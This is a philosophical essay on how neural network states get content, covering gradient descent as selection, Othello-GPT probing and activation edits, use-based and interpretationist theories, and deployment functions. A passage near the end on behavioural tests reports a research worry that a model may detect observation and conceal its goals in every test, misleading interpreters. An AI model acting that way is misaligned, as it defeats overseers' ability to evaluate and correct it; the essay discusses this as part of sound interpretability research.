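A tiny invented network shows what the algorithm keeps. Two channels, *a* and *b*, feed one output, and each is always either +1 or −1. Channel *a* is +1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, while *b* varies at random. The output is wa + vb. It should be +1 for left and −1 for right, and the loss is half the squared error. Averaged over many mazes, each step changes the two weights by

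Δw = η(1 − w)

Δv = −ηv

Whatever values the weights start with, w approaches 1 and v approaches 0. Training keeps the connection to the channel that carries useful information and removes the connection to the other. The finished network depends on *a* because doing so reduced the error. A selected function requires this kind of explanation, in which a part is there because of what it did.

However, biologists usually think of selection as working on variants that arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas gradient descent calculates a helpful change and makes only that one. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* compares this with selective breeding, where people also control the variation among offspring. The comparison helps only partly, because a breeder still chooses among animals that exist, while gradient descent never produces the worse alternatives. *Evolution, Future of AI,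 and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in the random weights a network starts with. Some patterns among these weights happen to be useful, and gradient descent strengthens them and weakens the rest. This account fits the invented network well, since both connections are present at the beginning. It fits less well when a mechanism forms late in training from weights that did nothing useful together at the start.

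Training is probably the right kind of process to give weights selected functions, though a philosopher who insists on blind variation and competing copies can reasonably deny this. Teleosemantics needs selection mainly because it explains why a part is there by its effects. Gradient descent supports this kind of explanation rather directly, since it computes the change to each weight from that weight's effect on the loss. If Garson is right that it is enough for some items to outlast others, the absence of copying doesn't matter either. The harder question is what training selects for.

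The invented network leaves that question open, because its equations would be the same if *a* responded to anything yellow, provided that the cheese was the only yellow thing. Useful effects also come in chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes antelope whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found richer pasture and so had more offspring. Natural selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. A language model also has a chain on its input side, since the world affects what people believe, their beliefs affect what they write, and their writing affects the model's activations. Philosophers who agree about teleosemantics disagree about which link in this chain the activations represent.

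### What text prediction selects for

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next, whether or not the sentence is true.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to a much simpler ancestor of these models. In a talk of the same name at Umeå University, Mallory identifies it as Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives every word a list of numbers called an embedding. One version adjusts a word's embedding until it is good at predicting which words appear nearby. The consumer is the part of the algorithm that turns embeddings into predictions, and it succeeds when the embedding matches the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory concludes that embeddings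 describe these contexts. The embedding of "Paris" would then represent that "Paris" often occurs near "France", rather than anything about the city.

Mallory also argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in content, as changes in a bee's dance do. In a well-known example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". On this account, this step would correspond to a difference in the surrounding words, such as more occurrences of "she" and fewer of "he".

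Mallory says that embeddings are both descriptive and directive. Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations. A vervet's alarm call might be one, if it means both "there's a leopard" and "get into the trees". Channel 55 might be another, if its patch means both "cheese there" and "go there". In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that teleosemantics, combined with the popular claim that simple representations are of this kind, implies that all representations are. If so, finding a state with directive content would not be enough to identify a system's goals, because every representation would have directive content.

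*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a conclusion like Mallory's about the activations of much larger models. It argues that appealing to selection history faces serious difficulties for these activations, and that before any further training they represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. This is plausible because training favours the text where it differs from the facts. If most of the training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, a state that followed the text would lower the loss, while one that followed the actual capital would raise it.

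In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively than in the rest of their paper, that predicting text can sometimes select for states that represent the world. To represent something, they say, a state must carry information about it, perhaps through many intermediate steps, and a selection process must have favoured the state because carrying that information was useful. The first condition is easy to meet. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others say and write, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

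For the second condition, they distinguish a model's immediate function of predicting the next word from further functions it serves by doing so. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model that memorised every description separately would need many more weights than one that worked out the situation and predicted the words from that. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation, at least where the situation strongly constrains what comes next.

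Their best example is a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its activations for whether a square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they changed the activations as if a disc had switched sides, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

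The list of moves completely determines the position, so a fact about the board always coincides with some fact about the list. But many different lists lead to the same position, and the same next moves are legal after all of them. The position therefore explains why one internal state is useful in all these cases. This makes "the square is mine" a better candidate for the state's content than a long disjunction of move sequences, on Millikan's theory and probably on Shea's.

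Ordinary text has no fixed rules that determine what may come next, and people write many things that are false. For these reasons, Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce content about the world only in limited domains. Williams, who starts from structural theories, considers it a serious possibility, but not an established fact, that models trained on text represent the world. The answer may also vary within a single model. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle, with contents in different formats. For example, a word's embedding could represent the contexts in which the word usually appears, while an activation some layers later tracks the state of a game.

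Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire new functions from examples in its input. For instance, a model shown a few colour words with their numerical coordinates on a colour scale may give coordinates for other colours, and whether it succeeds depends on the colours. This stretches the idea of selection a good deal, because no weights change and the model retains nothing from the process once the input is gone.

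### What human ratings select for

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further to make it useful. In one form, preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage. They imagine judges who prefer whichever answer is more accurate. Training then strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the things the answers describe. The model can still make mistakes, but whether an answer counts as a success now depends partly on what the world is like.

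*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* agrees that fine-tuning changes what the states represent, but holds that it redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. If all the judges believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will prefer an answer that repeats the myth, and training will strengthen whatever produced it. A state that tracks the judges' opinions does well whether or not they are right, while a state that tracks the facts does equally well only when they are right. So if the judges go by what they already believe, agreement with their beliefs explains the pattern of reward better than accuracy does.

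This argument is weaker when something other than opinion determines the rating. A judge who looks up the answer can discover that the model was right and the judge was wrong. If a grading program runs the model's code, the score depends on what the code does. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which some internal states persist because they help choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world. So whether a state represents beliefs or the world may depend on the kind of feedback that shaped it, even within one model.

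Proponents of this view don't think a camera or a body is enough by itself to expand what a model represents. A model trained only to match pictures with captions may represent nothing beyond what the matching requires. A language model also doesn't acquire new content when engineers attach it to a robot whose separate controller carries out its commands.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises a more general objection. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose internal states were favoured by natural selection because they helped the animals feed and flee. Language models, by contrast, were selected for linguistic adequacy. Any connection their training has with the world comes from human raters, and Cojocariu thinks this inherited connection can't replace the animals' direct contact with what they eat and avoid. Coelho Mollo and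 Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on human intermediaries makes the models substantially different from biological organisms. Their uranium example shows that information can pass through intermediaries, but Cojocariu's objection is about what training selects for, so the reply has to come from the details of the feedback.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a different objection. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning, a comparatively small addition, determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate, since many simple animals have states with content. That seems right, but it leaves them committed to the view that two models could behave identically and differ in what their states represent.

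### The same weights with a different history

They accept that an untrained language model's states would represent nothing, even if its random starting weights, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly matched those of a model that had been pre-trained and fine-tuned. On their view, a model that had only been pre-trained and reached the same weights by luck would have whatever content pre-training can supply, but none of the content that the fine-tuned model gets from fine-tuning.

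The case is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea replies that Swampman would begin to acquire contents once he started learning from his successes and failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly allow that even brief fine-tuning would start to give the accidental model functions.

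A probe, a patching experiment or a steering vector would give identical results on the two models, so examining their weights and activations could not reveal the difference in content. If standard teleosemantics is true, interpretability researchers cannot establish what a network's states represent by looking only inside it, but this is not because they need to know the network's goals.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by separating functions from history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait's function is what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, including survival, development and reproduction. With an account like Piccinini's, we could learn much more about content from the system's present condition. But the standard theories use history to explain content without appealing to a system's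 present goals. Piccinini's account would bring goals back into the explanation, and the goals it relies on have no obvious counterpart in a maze agent or a language model.

Teleosemantics also suggests how to choose among the rival interpretations of the truth direction. "True", "commonly believed" and "usual in the training text" all fit the activations well, so researchers need to find out which one explains why training produced the direction. In the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues built, the explanation was what the training text usually said. For a large model, researchers could look for popular myths in the training text, check how the judges rated answers that repeated them, or train copies with those ratings reversed and see how the direction changes. Outsiders rarely have the records or the money for this. The direction may also represent none of these three properties.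 Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a system with such an unusual history may have "alien" contents, features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept.

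## The view that content comes from how a state is used

On other theories, a state's content depends on its current use in the system, not on training history. Its use includes how later processing uses it and how the system behaves as a result. A network that reached a fine-tuned model's weights by luck would use its states exactly as that model does, so these theories imply that the two would represent the same things in the same surroundings.

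Some philosophers who hold this view look at the role a single state plays between input and output. Interpretationists start from the whole system and hold that it has the beliefs and goals that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. The difference matters for the circularity argument because only interpretationists make the system's own goals part of what fixes content.

### The role of a state in processing

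Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a language model that wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model's activations can represent parts of speech, and can represent them wrongly. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

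- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The first criterion needs only a successful probe. If the property has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. For the second, a researcher has to remove the information and see whether performance suffers. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for those layers, and counts an edit as removing information only if it makes every plausible probe less certain. If h is an activation vector, a(h) the edited vector and g a probe, the requirement is

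H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every accurate probe of a suitable kind, which normally means a linear one that is no larger than necessary. A probe that gives 90% to "singular" and 10% to "plural" has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and an edit that brings it to 50% each raises this to 1 bit. If the model's outputs then get worse, the model was using the information.

The edit also has to leave other information alone. Given "The man with the children [blank] at us", a model may prefer "waves" to "wave" because it represents both which nouns are singular and how the sentence fits together. An edit aimed at the first could damage the second, so the researcher checks that probes for sentence structure still make the same predictions. As for the third criterion, a vector misrepresents an input when it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks, which usually harms performance.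 (Whether there can be error without any standard of success is a separate question.)

"Worse" here means worse at the task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs and a "goodness measure" on outputs. The task has the same role as Shea's task function, but Harding stipulates it instead of deriving it from training. A researcher can therefore apply the criteria without knowing the network's history or goals, but has to choose which performance to explain. The same activations may represent a property relative to one task but not another.

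Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, wants a definition without this relativity. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions, which are sufficient together but perhaps not all necessary:

- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system is able to exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
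- Role: the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman's running example is a map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit what it shows about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nothing a driver does with the map depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it. Behaviour is "robust" if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman deliberately limits the conditions to descriptive states and sets directive ones aside.

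Yetman leaves the task out of the definition of representation because a representation should explain behaviour across many tasks. The map helps explain how the driver gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and how the driver would get between any two other places in the city. Defining representation separately for each journey would lose that common explanation.

Success must also be given up as a criterion, and Harding's third criterion with it. A driver who holds the map with its compass pointing the wrong way and follows its right turns only half the time will consistently fail, yet still has a map. Conversely, a map that is wrong about everything except the highways works perfectly for someone who drives only on highways. Success therefore depends on the procedure that uses the map as well as on the map's accuracy.

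The argument about success proves less than it seems to. The map of Toronto keeps its content when the driver misreads it because that content was already fixed by something other than the driver's use: cartographers made the map to show the city's streets. But if the later layers of a network always treated a certain state as a sign that the cheese was on the right, it would be odd to insist that the state really meant "left" and that the network consistently misused it.

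The definition no longer mentions a task, but the word "robust" is another reason why applying it still requires one. Yetman discusses a language model that classified a second sentence as following from a first if it used only words from the first. This worked on common test sets and failed on others. Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends partly on the task and environment, and that an investigator explaining the model's good scores will judge differently from one testing its grasp of language in general.

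The four conditions are also better at showing that a state represents something than at showing what it represents. In every training maze, going to the cheese also meant going to the reward, so the mouse's behaviour there was related to both. Yetman acknowledges having said nothing about how content is determined.

Inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, hold that a state's content depends on which other states lead to it and which it leads to. A state means "plus" if, combined with states for 2 and 3, it leads to a state for 5, and similarly for other numbers. Chalmers observes that information works well for the content of perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Inferential-role theories handle abstract concepts better, though they often support several contents equally well. Internal roles alone also can't connect a system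 to one part of the world rather than another with the same structure. Harding explains that defenders either add a separate account of reference or count "long-armed" roles, which extend into the system's surroundings.

### Othello-GPT

The best-studied test of these ideas is the network trained on Othello. This line of work began with chess in 2021, when Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves. The model's predictions suggested that it was keeping track of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside a network. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and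 another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games made up of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% before training. Another copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's top predictions were legal 99.98% of the time on games it had never seen. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network doesn't merely look up stored answers, since a lookup table would have no entries for games left out of training.

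Li and colleagues next trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but slightly larger, nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so training the network had made a difference.

To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They edited several layers in turn, because later layers otherwise restored the old information from earlier activations. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors and the new ones 0.12. The edits also worked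 for positions that no legal game could reach, averaging 0.06 errors, a result that memorised games can't explain.

The probes were nonlinear, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe, rather than the model, might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of whoever was about to move. A linear probe for the new labels was 99.6% accurate at its best layer, while a linear probe for the colours was about 75% accurate. Black and white take turns, so a probe for "black" would have to read the same direction one way on odd moves and the opposite way on even moves, which a linear probe can't do. Edits also became simpler, because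 adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method.

An informational theory has trouble explaining why "mine" describes these states better than "black", since anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either from the other. How the network uses the states helps explain this. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and their colour makes no further difference. The network combines each state with the states for neighbouring squares to predict legal moves, which is the role that "mine" should have. Here "mine" means only "belonging to whoever moves next", because the network predicts both players' moves rather than playing as one of them.

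Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer, before it finishes representing the board. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the representation and a shortcut.

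*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found evidence of the board's layout in seven language models. *How High Is 0.6?* examined how much of the original result a much simpler record could explain. That record shows who had played on each square but leaves out captures. The linear "mine or yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that record and the true board, so the activations do reflect captures.

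Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks further on small artificial datasets in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that organises what it learns by board position should give the same answer for two lists of moves that reach the same position, and often different answers for different positions. The Othello networks tended instead to organise it by the set of legal next moves, treating positions that allowed the same moves alike.

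The network probably represents both the legal moves and the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure, widely accepted in earlier work, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. Such a network might carry mainly the result of the second step over to a new problem. Vafa and colleagues test what a network does when it learns something new, while the edits show what it uses in its original task, and the use view gives no obvious reason to prefer either kind of evidence.

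In *MetaOthello*, the most recent work, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied the rules as well as the board by training networks on pairs of games. One pair had identical rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the board in the two games looked unrelated at first, but after a single rotation per layer their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The squares therefore have nearly the same internal roles under both sets of names. To know which square a state stands for, a researcher also has to trace its connection to the names in the input, as defenders of long-armed roles would expect.

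Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes on the activations can distinguish legal from illegal moves, and can also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves to an occupied square, moves that capture nothing and moves out of turn. A state can register that a move breaks a rule without doing anything to prevent such moves, so registering illegality is not enough to make it a state of disapproval or an aim to obey the rules. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the activations they found cause anything.

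None of this research required knowing Othello-GPT's goals. A human player wants to finish with more discs, but Li and colleagues trained the network only to continue games legally, using moves chosen without any strategy. They could identify the state of a square without supposing that the network was trying to win, or to do anything at all. They did need the rules of Othello, which supplied the labels for the probes and the standard for judging the edits. In Harding's terms, that standard is part of a task.

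Further training could make a copy of the model pick the legal move most likely to lose. The copy could keep the same directions for "mine" and "yours", and editing them would still change which moves it treated as legal. Its goal, if it had one, would be the opposite of a player's, but these states would have the same descriptive content.

Li and colleagues suggest that one can infer a system's purpose from the content of its representations. For each square, they measured how much changing the network's internal representation of that square would reduce the probability of its chosen move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In another network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, many other squares mattered too, which fits the way experts choose moves. The researchers remark that an experienced player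 might guess the first network's goal from these patterns without knowing how it was trained.

This reverses the order in the circularity argument, where the investigator must know the goal before reading the content. But the player would be guessing what training had rewarded. The second network learned to predict the moves of people who wanted to win, and it could do so without having that goal itself. Othello is also an unusually easy case because researchers know its exact rules and can list every fact about the board, while nobody has such a list for a model trained on ordinary text.

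### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretationists would begin with behaviour rather than with directions and squares. The philosopher W. V. Quine had imagined a translator who must work out an unknown language with no dictionary and no interpreter, and in 1973 Donald Davidson developed the idea into a project called radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter observes only a speaker's behaviour, including speech, and has to work out together what the speaker believes, wants and means. If a woman looks at a clear sky and says a sentence that the interpreter had taken to mean "it's raining", she may be mistaken, be lying, or mean something else.

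Lewis's problem about Karl, posed in reply to Davidson, gives the interpreter much more information, including all the physical facts about Karl's brain. Daniel Dennett went back to relying on behaviour. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that if these predictions are reliable, as they are when we play against a chess computer, that is enough for the system to have beliefs and desires.

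Chalmers proposes a third starting point for AI, the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. The interpreter uses these facts to work out the system's propositional attitudes, or simpler counterparts for systems that may not have minds. Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. Its eventual product would be a "thought log" that records the system's important attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might show that the program has the goal of winning, assigns an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

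Chalmers notes that Lewis's problem cannot be solved in practice for people because we know too little about their brains. Researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of a network's computations, but they lack a complete theory of which attitudes those computations amount to.

These theories rely heavily on the principle that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks this is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire anything. But the principle constrains beliefs and desires only together, so an interpreter can make almost any desire fit by changing the supposed belief. For example, a mouse that runs to an empty corner might want to be in the corner, or it might want cheese and believe that the cheese is there.

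Principles of charity limit this freedom. Davidson's interpreter has to treat the speaker's beliefs as largely true and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, because someone who appears to be wrong about nearly everything has probably been misunderstood. Lewis's version also covers desires. Karl, the person being interpreted, should turn out to believe and want roughly what someone with his evidence and upbringing ought to, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

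The principle of charity counts against attributing to the mouse the false belief that the cheese is in the corner, since the cheese is plainly visible in the image the network receives. The attribution is even harder to defend if an interpreter looks inside the network and finds that the patch in channel 55 lies over the real cheese while the mouse runs to the corner.

Charity about desires helps much less. We know roughly what it is reasonable for a person to want, but nobody knows what a maze-solving network ought to want. Safety researchers worry that a capable system might want something no sensible person would, and charity may even mislead them, because an interpreter who starts by assuming reasonable desires will need more evidence to discover unreasonable ones.

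Some researchers apply similar constraints to internal states. Friedman and Duede summarise four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein for counting a state in a language model as a belief. Such states should be accurate where we would expect the system to be right, fit together, occur across different subjects, and guide what the system does. The first two conditions closely resemble the principle of charity.

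Chalmers describes an experiment that shows why coherence matters. Researchers adjusted a middle layer of a language model so that it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a change of belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". On an interpretationist view, this inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the model had a definite belief about the tower's location.

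For an interpretationist, content depends on the system's goals, since an interpreter can't assign beliefs without also assigning desires that make sense of the behaviour. On this view, step 2 of the circularity argument is true in the sense that step 3 needs. But interpretationists deny that anyone has to know the goals first, because the interpreter looks for the beliefs and goals that together best fit the evidence, much as one solves two equations for two unknowns. This leaves open whether the evidence allows only one solution.

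Interpretationism attributes beliefs to the mouse as a whole, while researchers usually make claims about the content of individual parts, such as channel 55. The best interpretation of the mouse might credit it with a belief about the cheese even if no single channel carried that belief. To get from the mouse's beliefs to the content of channel 55, we would also need something like Harding's or Yetman's conditions.

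### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who look for beliefs and goals should study behaviour first. They object to the common method of listing the features of belief, finding an internal state with those features, and concluding that the system has beliefs. Many states would pass this test without being beliefs.

Friedman and Duede's main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A builder who thinks a ladder is probably sound may still treat it as unsound when a fall would be fatal. Acceptance depends on the stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and not to the stakes. Both affect what a system does, and both can be fairly coherent and occur across many subjects, so a probe trained on true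 and false sentences won't separate them. Friedman and Duede say that a researcher has to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does to tell them apart.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Williams examined a language model that planned the last word of a rhyming line. The model seemed to settle on one word, but another rhyming word kept influencing how it wrote the line. Williams took this as a sign that the state lacked the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. Looking at the two states alone won't show whether the model was uncommitted or was prudently keeping an alternative available.

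They support their case with a neuroscience example from a 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing weak electric fields, and adjust those fields when another fish's would interfere. Scientists first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce signals that affect only a small area. They then tried the narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

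Friedman and Duede regard the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. Friedman and Duede require less than Davidson or Dennett because they don't insist on describing the results in terms of beliefs and desires. A researcher could therefore predict when a model will be reliable without settling whether it believes anything.

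Experiments on networks trained on Othello games offer some support for their approach. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa's group, in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. A network trained on random games didn't have these problems. Anyone who relied on a probe's accuracy on ordinary games could easily have missed the first network's failures.

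But behaviour alone doesn't settle what is going on inside a system. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might succeed because she has a map, because she tried every road, or because she likes turning right in a town where enough right turns lead to the school. She might also have a perfect map and fail because of roadworks. Friedman and Duede could answer that we should close a road or start her somewhere else. This would expose the habit of turning right, but it wouldn't necessarily distinguish a map from a patient search. We could test that more directly by changing the map.

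Behavioural tests are also least reliable when a model hides its goals, which is when safety researchers most need them. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may strategically change its behaviour when it detects observation. If it conceals a goal in every test, an interpreter who has only the test results will assign it the wrong goal, and the mistake will look reasonable under the principle of charity.

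## The view that content depends on the purposes of designers, users or investigators

People know what they use a model for, even if the model conceals its own goals. A company, for example, knows that it deployed a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If these purposes fix content, an investigator could learn what a network's states represent before learning what goals, if any, the network has.

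Symbols plausibly get their meanings from the purposes of the people who make and use them. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats symbolic representation as a three-way relation in which X represents Y for Z, where Z is a person or a group. A red pin marks hospitals on one map and restaurants on another because of how people make and read the maps. Dretske avoided appealing to such purposes so that his theory wouldn't presuppose minds, but a theory of artificial networks can take human minds for granted and leave other theories to explain how those minds get their contents.

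### Functions that come from deployment

Williams defends such a theory in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk scheduled for the July conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026). "Etiological" functions are selected functions, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meanings. AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for their own ends. On Williams's definition, a system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

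In the earlier paper on structural correspondences, Williams took the standard of success from training, but here it comes from the system's job. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a chatbot whose job is to answer factual questions would fail by answering "Warsaw" when asked for the capital, even if its training favoured that answer.

It is less obvious how a component could have a function of this kind. A watchmaker fits a spring to drive the wheels, but nobody put channel 55 into the maze agent to track cheese. Training produced the channel, and Mini and colleagues found it later. Williams cites a contrary argument from Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). Hurshman argues that a part can get its function from engineers' intentions only if the engineers have certain beliefs about how the part works. They have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque neural network,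 so those parts have no functions derived from intentions.

Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams argues that forming the plates was the minerals' function, since this is how they contributed to the intended result. In general, a component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. Suppose a games company uses the maze agent to fetch cheese, and channel 55 helps by carrying information about where the cheese is. Carrying that information is then the channel's function, and the channel represents the cheese's position.

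A defender of Hurshman could grant that the minerals were useful but deny that they had a function. A weaker notion, associated with Robert Cummins, already covers whatever a part contributes to the workings of a whole. Williams answers that people required the concrete to withstand the sea, and that this requirement also applies to its parts. On this view, minerals that failed to form plates would be malfunctioning, not just behaving differently. The two sides agree about what the Romans knew and what the minerals did, so their dispute is partly about the word "function". It matters for a theory of content because a standard for the whole can supply a standard for the part. A state that ought to carry information about the cheese, but becomes active for an empty square, fails that standard and so misrepresents.

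Selected functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation too. Williams prefers deployment functions because they suit the aims of interpretability researchers, who want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. Those aims mostly concern how a model does its present job. But some failures can be explained only by referring to a model's history. Langosco and colleagues had to mention where the cheese had been during training to explain why their mouse ran to an empty corner.

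Deployment functions have the advantage of not needing a history. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of a newly invented gadget, which may have a clear function even though no selection process has favoured it. Similarly, the network that reached a fine-tuned model's weights by luck would acquire that model's deployment functions once somebody gave it the same job.

Philosophers disagree about whether an artefact's function depends on people's purposes. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that it comes from a history like the one Millikan describes for organisms, not from makers' intentions or current uses. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, argues that function depends on both intentions and reproduction. Either theory could apply to AI systems, since companies keep and copy the models that serve their customers well.

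### What a language model is a model of

Williams's definition lets anyone who uses a system give it a function. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a user's intentions aren't enough to determine what something represents. Someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map. If the user's intentions determined what the map represented, it would be a very bad map of Brussels, and nobody could ever misuse a map. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a map or model represents. Makers, institutions and established practice can all set these norms.

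Ruyant asks what a whole language model represents, in the way an engineer's model represents a bridge, not what one of its activations represents. The answer is a class of appropriate texts. Developers begin to define this class when they filter the training data, for instance by removing insults and favouring text that resembles Wikipedia. They define it further when they use human ratings to make the model a helpful assistant. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how an appropriate exchange would go, and users who take its sentences as direct claims about the world are misusing it.

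This puts Ruyant at odds with Williams over one of the most common uses of chatbots, although both derive content from human purposes. Ruyant points out that language models process pieces of text that needn't correspond to anything in the world, such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired". Developers also train the models on text and call them language models. These points aren't decisive. Single letters don't stand for things in the world either, but the words they form do. The norms may also support Williams's view, because developers sell chatbots as assistants and many people ask them about the world. Ruyant replies that vendors can encourage misuse, and that people mostly use the models to process text and only pretend to converse with them. The second point is a claim about people's habits, and Ruyant acknowledges that companies increasingly deploy the models as assistants and even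 let them make decisions.

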